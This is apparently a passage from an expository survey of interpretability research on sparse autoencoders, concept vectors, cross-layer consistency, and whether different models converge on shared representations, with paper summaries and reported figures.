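Some concepts may not fit a single feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that SAEs cover curved structures with many local, partly redundant features. The shape of such a structure is then visible only in groups of features. The loop of months could be one example.

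### Sensible names for random directions

Sensible feature names do not by themselves show that a dictionary's directions are the model's own concepts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. A language model described each feature, and the score measured how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for trained models. But the features of random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those of trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A feature such as "inner conflict" is therefore unlikely to come from a random model.

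Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version they fixed the dictionary directions at random values, and in another they let the directions move only slightly from such values. The randomised versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and came about as close on tests of finding and editing concepts.

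If the directions are fixed, the cosines between them are too, and training can only determine which concept each direction represents. Good scores for individual features therefore can't show that the distances between features are meaningful. A useful control for the Golden Gate Bridge map would be to have people judge its neighbourhoods alongside those from a fixed random dictionary, without knowing which dictionary each came from.

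Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some of which appeared much more often than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the best recovered 43 per cent. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the directions used to make them.

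### Adding "capital of" inside a model

A model whose vectors form parallelograms doesn't necessarily use the offsets to answer questions. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for direct evidence that models do, mainly in GPT2-Medium, a small model with 24 layers. Each layer adds vectors to a running representation of the next word, and applying the model's output step early shows its top prediction at that point. They gave the model an example about another country, then asked for the capital of Poland. The top prediction was "Poland" in the middle layers, then changed to "Warsaw" when a feedforward network, the part of a layer that processes each position separately, added its vector.

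Merullo and colleagues saved that vector and inserted it while the model read a meaningless repeated sequence, "table mug free China". If the vector represents "capital of", the result should be "Beijing", and it was. They did the same for changing a word to upper case and for the past tense:

| Task | Correct word came first (%) | Insertion had no real effect (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World capitals | 21.3 | 37 |
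| Upper case | 53.5 | 4 |
| Past tense | 7.8 | 19 |

Even when the correct word didn't come first, it usually moved up in the ranking. The average rank of the right capital improved from about 10th to 3rd. In GPT-J, a larger model, the method worked well on the upper-case task but only weakly on the other two. The vector came from a single question, so its effect on other countries is good evidence of a shared offset, but it doesn't show whether similar countries have similar vectors.

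The model seems to use this addition only to recall something that isn't in the prompt. When the prompt already contained the answer, the model's best guess became "Warsaw" without first being "Poland". In the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, removing 24 feedforward networks reduced accuracy on naming an object's colour to 1 per cent when the prompt gave the colour in lower case and the answer had to be capitalised. Accuracy fell by only 17 per cent when the model could copy the colour word unchanged.

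The kind of relation also matters. In six further tasks, Merullo and colleagues found the same two-stage pattern for adding "un-" to adjectives and for verb endings, but only sometimes for plurals. They didn't find it for many-to-one relations, such as from a person to a nationality or from an animal to its kind. As in the word-analogy tests, a single offset can't represent such relations. GPT2-Medium still gave the right nationality 73 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the "un-" adjectives, so it must have another way to recall nationalities.

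## Comparing concepts across layers and networks

Researchers also want to know whether a network's fifth and tenth layers represent "dog" in the same way, and whether two networks arrange the same concepts similarly. They can't answer either question by taking the cosine between the two "dog" vectors, because the axes of the two spaces are generally unrelated.

### Rotating one space

Suppose network A has a two-unit layer, and network B is a copy of A with that layer's space rotated by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The next layer's weights in B undo the rotation, so both networks give the same output for every picture.

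| Concept | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| dog | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| cat | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| car | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

Within either network, the cosine is 0.8 for dog and cat, 0.6 for cat and car, and 0 for dog and car. Between the networks, "dog" in A has a cosine of 0 with "dog" in B, while "car" in A has a cosine of 1 with "dog" in B. Rotating one network's space by a different angle would change the cosines between the networks but not those within them. If the two layers have different numbers of units, the cosine between their vectors isn't defined.

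A network's design limits which changes to a layer's activations its other weights can undo. In an ordinary image network, they can undo a reordering of the layer's units, which is enough to make cosines between networks meaningless. Many language models scale each activation vector to a standard length before the next step uses it. For such models, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) proves that the weights can undo rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale, but not stretching of single axes. Park and colleagues showed that the output probabilities alone don't determine the angles between a language model's vectors. Scaling to a standard length fixes these angles, but two separately trained models can still have different axes.

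Neighbouring layers of a language model are a partial exception, because each layer adds its output to a running vector and so uses the same axes as the layer before. But this also means that cosines between these layers can easily be high, even for pseudo-concepts made from random texts.

### One concept in two layers

Nicolson and colleagues proposed a test that needs no shared axes. Let f be the part of the network that turns the activations a of an earlier layer into those of a later one. A vector u in the earlier layer and a vector v in the later one are "consistent" if, for every input,

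f(a + u) = f(a) + v

Adding u early then has exactly the same effect on the network as adding v late.

They prove that this is possible only if f has the form

f(a) = g(a) + Ma + b

where M is a nonzero matrix, b is a constant and g is periodic along u, which means that g returns to the same value whenever a moves by u. To see why, choose a matrix M with Mu = v and subtract Ma from f(a). Moving by u changes f(a) and Ma by the same amount, v, so the remainder must repeat.

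Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that a network would contain a periodic function whose period happens to match a CAV. But a function that is constant along the concept's direction u also counts as periodic, so a network meets the condition if it is linear along that direction. For example, f(x, y) = (x, y²) is not linear, but adding (1, 0) to its input always has the same effect as adding (1, 0) to its output.

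Real networks usually fail even this condition because of the ReLU, a common step that replaces negative values with zero. Raising a unit's value by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1 if the value was 2, but leaves the output at zero if the value was −2, so no single v can match both cases.

To measure how inconsistent CAVs are, Nicolson and colleagues computed the length of the difference between f(a + u) and f(a) + v, with u and v each scaled to about 1 per cent of the typical activation length in its layer. For "striped" in ResNet-50, the later layer's CAV gave a smaller error than random vectors. A v optimised to minimise the error gave a smaller error still, but not zero. This best v is a kind of average of the changes u causes in the later layer, so the remaining error shows that those changes differ from picture to picture.

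They suspect that CAVs in different layers capture different components of a concept. When they generated pictures to match the CAVs for "car", the pictures for earlier layers showed box-like shapes, and those for later layers showed recognisable sections of cars. If they are right, "car" could have different neighbours in different layers without any of the vectors being wrong.

Researchers can also compare CAVs from different layers by their effect on the output, which all layers share. Nicolson and colleagues counted the layers in which a concept's TCAV score for a class was above the average for random CAVs. If p is the share of such layers, the agreement score is |2p − 1|. It is 1 if the concept raises the output in every layer or lowers it in every layer, and 0 if the layers are evenly split. The mean score was 0.841 on the synthetic Elements images and 0.868 for 16 concepts and 6 classes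 in ResNet-50.

Those means correspond to about 92 and 93 per cent of layers sharing the majority sign. Eight layers with random signs would score about 0.27 on average. But 23 per cent of the class and concept pairs in Elements and 14 per cent in ResNet-50 scored 0.5 or less. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although the classifiers detected shapes with more than 93 per cent accuracy in both. A researcher who tests only one layer could therefore report the opposite of the next layer's result.

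### Regions and rankings

Researchers can compare two networks that share no layers by showing them the same images. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) did this in *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs* with three object detectors, YOLOv5, SSD and Faster R-CNN, which differ in design but were all trained on MS COCO.

One method used by Mikriukov and colleagues compares regions of a picture. An algorithm finds a few frequent activation patterns in a layer, without labels, and maps where each occurs in the picture. The researchers enlarged these maps to the size of the picture, kept the strongest areas, and computed the intersection over union for each pair of patterns from two networks.

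Five patterns were extracted per layer from the celebrity portraits of CelebA. In the best-matching layers, each pattern had one clear counterpart in the other networks. The five patterns corresponded to hair, upper face, lower face, neck and background. Ten patterns were extracted per layer from MS COCO photographs of people. Many of these had no counterpart or no clear meaning, but inspecting the closest pairs revealed patterns for legs, head and background.

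The result may be clearer on portraits partly because the pictures are so uniform. Hair is nearly always at the top and the neck at the bottom, so a pattern that marked the top of every picture would overlap with "hair". Comparing one network's regions on one portrait with another network's regions on a different portrait would show how much of the overlap comes from position alone.

Their other method uses CAVs for a named concept, such as "head". In each network, they computed the cosine between the CAV and the activation for each of 200 pictures, then correlated the two lists. If three pictures have cosines of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 in one network and 0.30, 0.12 and −0.06 in the other, the correlation is 1. Each cosine is computed within one network's space, and only the cosines are compared across networks.

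The correlations were generally highest between layers at the same relative depth, so a layer halfway through a short network best matched one about halfway through a long network. Faster R-CNN was unusual because two separate groups of its layers, one near the start and one in the middle, matched the same layers of the other networks. Correlations were again higher for the face concepts than for the body parts.

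These results suggest that the detectors learned similar concepts in a similar order, but they don't show that the detectors place the concepts at similar distances from one another. Correlating the list for "head" in one network with the list for "torso" in the other could measure those distances, but the lists would also correlate because most photographs with a head also show a torso.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

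Comparing similarity matrices, as Fong and Vedaldi did for 24 embedding spaces, directly tests the distances between concepts. In the rotation example, networks A and B have identical similarity matrices even though cosines between A's vectors and B's vectors are meaningless.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that such matrices become more alike as networks grow larger and more capable, because the networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

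They measured agreement by how much lists of nearest neighbours overlapped, as Raman and colleagues did for bird attributes, but with ten neighbours per list. The items compared were single pictures or texts rather than concept vectors. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of 19 standard tasks agreed more with one another.

Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Language models that were better at predicting text matched vision models more closely, and the relation was roughly linear. The highest score was 0.16, meaning that the two models shared, on average, fewer than two of the ten nearest neighbours of each picture-caption pair. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

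They found only a very weak trend with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is roughly the cosine between two whole similarity matrices after centring. They preferred to compare near neighbours because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. Their main result is therefore evidence about near neighbours, the weakest of the four meanings of "preserves similarity".

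They attribute the convergence to co-occurrence. They consider networks that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together, and prove that in an idealised world the inner product of the two observations' vectors equals the observations' PMI plus a constant. If pictures and text both record every event without losing information, the PMI values are the same for both, and so are the inner products. In one test, colour similarities computed from co-occurrence in pictures and those computed from language models both resembled the similarities people perceive.

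Captions lose information, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, and longer captions improved the agreement. But even complete convergence would not make the vectors measure similarity in meaning, because on their account every network would converge on the same co-occurrence structure.

### How much structure is shared

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when their representations have nothing in common. Random vectors with many more dimensions than there are items are all nearly at right angles to each other. Two unrelated networks with such vectors would both have similarity matrices close to the identity matrix, so their CKA would be close to 1. Deeper networks can also score higher by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the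 other and report the best match. For networks with 12 and 32 layers, that is the highest of 384 scores.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing of pictures and captions many times, find the best match across layers each time, and count only agreement above what shuffling produces. After this correction, the trend towards agreement between whole matrices largely disappeared. The networks still shared neighbours, but the distances to those neighbours did not agree. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on which things are near each other.

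Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether vision and language models even share nearest neighbours. Among only 1,024 pictures, the closest match for a car may be whichever other car is in the set. Among millions, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. When they enlarged the comparison set to 15 million items, agreement between a vision model and a language model on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

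That is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million at this size. Agreement also stayed stable as the set grew when the number of neighbours was kept at 1 per cent of all items. The two kinds of model therefore arrange items similarly at a coarse scale but not at a fine one. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend when ability is measured by tests of reasoning or knowledge.

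One measurement by Koepke and colleagues comes close to a comparison of concept vectors. They averaged each model's vectors over the pictures, or captions, of each ImageNet class, and then compared the distances between classes across models. The rank correlation of these distances was 0.79 between vision and language, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. The 0.79 is high, but as with GoogLeNet, a few broad divisions could produce it, and here there is some evidence that they did. For single pictures and captions, the correlation peaked at 0.75 when they kept only the three strongest patterns in each model, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest.

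Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strength. Identical distances imply the same order of distances, which implies the same neighbours, but neither implication works in reverse. The Platonic hypothesis is that distances agree, but its main evidence concerns only neighbours.

Shi and colleagues also answer both critiques. In one family of language models, correcting for the best match across layers turned a rising trend with model size (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). They could predict this drop from properties of the individual models, so it needn't reflect a lack of shared structure. When they compared fixed layers, the trend in CKA kept its original direction. A fixed number of neighbours also covers shorter distances in a larger set, which explains at least part of the fall that Koepke and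 colleagues reported. Shi and colleagues conclude that convergence of the whole geometry remains an open question.

Shared architecture may also explain some of the agreement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and attributed part of their similarity to design, based on a comparison with random models. The similarity was concentrated in how the models processed the input, and was strongest on hard problems where their reasoning failed.

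### Finding the rotation

If two spaces differ only by a rotation, a researcher can find the rotation from some of the concepts and test it on the others. In the example, the vectors for "dog" and "car" determine the 90-degree turn. Applying it to "cat" in A gives (−0.6, 0.8), which is the vector for "cat" in B. After this rotation, cosines between the networks are meaningful. If B's space had also been stretched, no rotation would fit.

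Murphy and Brostow tried this with vectors for words inside language models. For each word, they computed the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many texts. The inner product of two such vectors predicts how much pushing the model towards one word also makes it more likely to produce the other. Pushing a model towards "dog", for example, should increase the likelihood of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor".

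In late layers, the tables of cosines from different families of language models had an average centered kernel alignment (CKA) of 0.78, corrected for the bias from limited samples. The average was 0.002 when the words were shuffled, but still 0.72 after removing what PMI and GloVe vectors could predict, so simple co-occurrence statistics don't explain most of the agreement.

They then fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. When they steered a model with a rotated vector from another model, the side effects on about 2,500 words had a rank correlation of 0.72 with those of the model's own vector. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.78. In middle layers, the rotation reached 0.78 and the unrestricted map 0.85. Because rotations preserve angles, most of what a linear map can transfer from one language model to another is consistent with similar angles in both.

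The rotation also worked between text and pictures, though not always well. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" from a text-only model, rotated it into Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures, and added it to one half of an image showing two dogs. Qwen3-VL then named an elephant in only that half. Over many such pairs of objects, the swap succeeded 92 per cent of the time.

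Qwen3-VL was trained on pictures with text, so the test was repeated on image classifiers trained without any text. In these classifiers, a rotated vector had only 23 per cent of the effect of the classifier's own vector. About two-thirds of that effect also appeared in neighbouring WordNet classes, so a vector for one breed of dog would mostly raise the scores of dogs in general. This fits Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that vision and language models share mainly coarse structure.

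Researchers can sometimes find the match without knowing any pairs. In the example, suppose the three vectors in B are unlabeled. The two that have a cosine of 0 with each other must be "dog" and "car", so the third is "cat". The vector that has a cosine of 0.8 with "cat" is "dog". This works only if the two tables of cosines agree closely enough and contain no ties. In 2018, Conneau and colleagues used a rotation to translate words between languages in this way, without a dictionary.

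Two studies from 2025 extended the idea. Jha and colleagues translated between embedding spaces by requiring that a vector translated into the other space and back return to its starting point. Schnaus and colleagues matched pictures with words without paired examples. Koepke and colleagues object that such results come from restricted settings and don't scale to real collections of pictures and text. Schnaus and colleagues, for instance, worked with sets of about 100 classes, where the coarse arrangement of the classes may be enough to identify each one.
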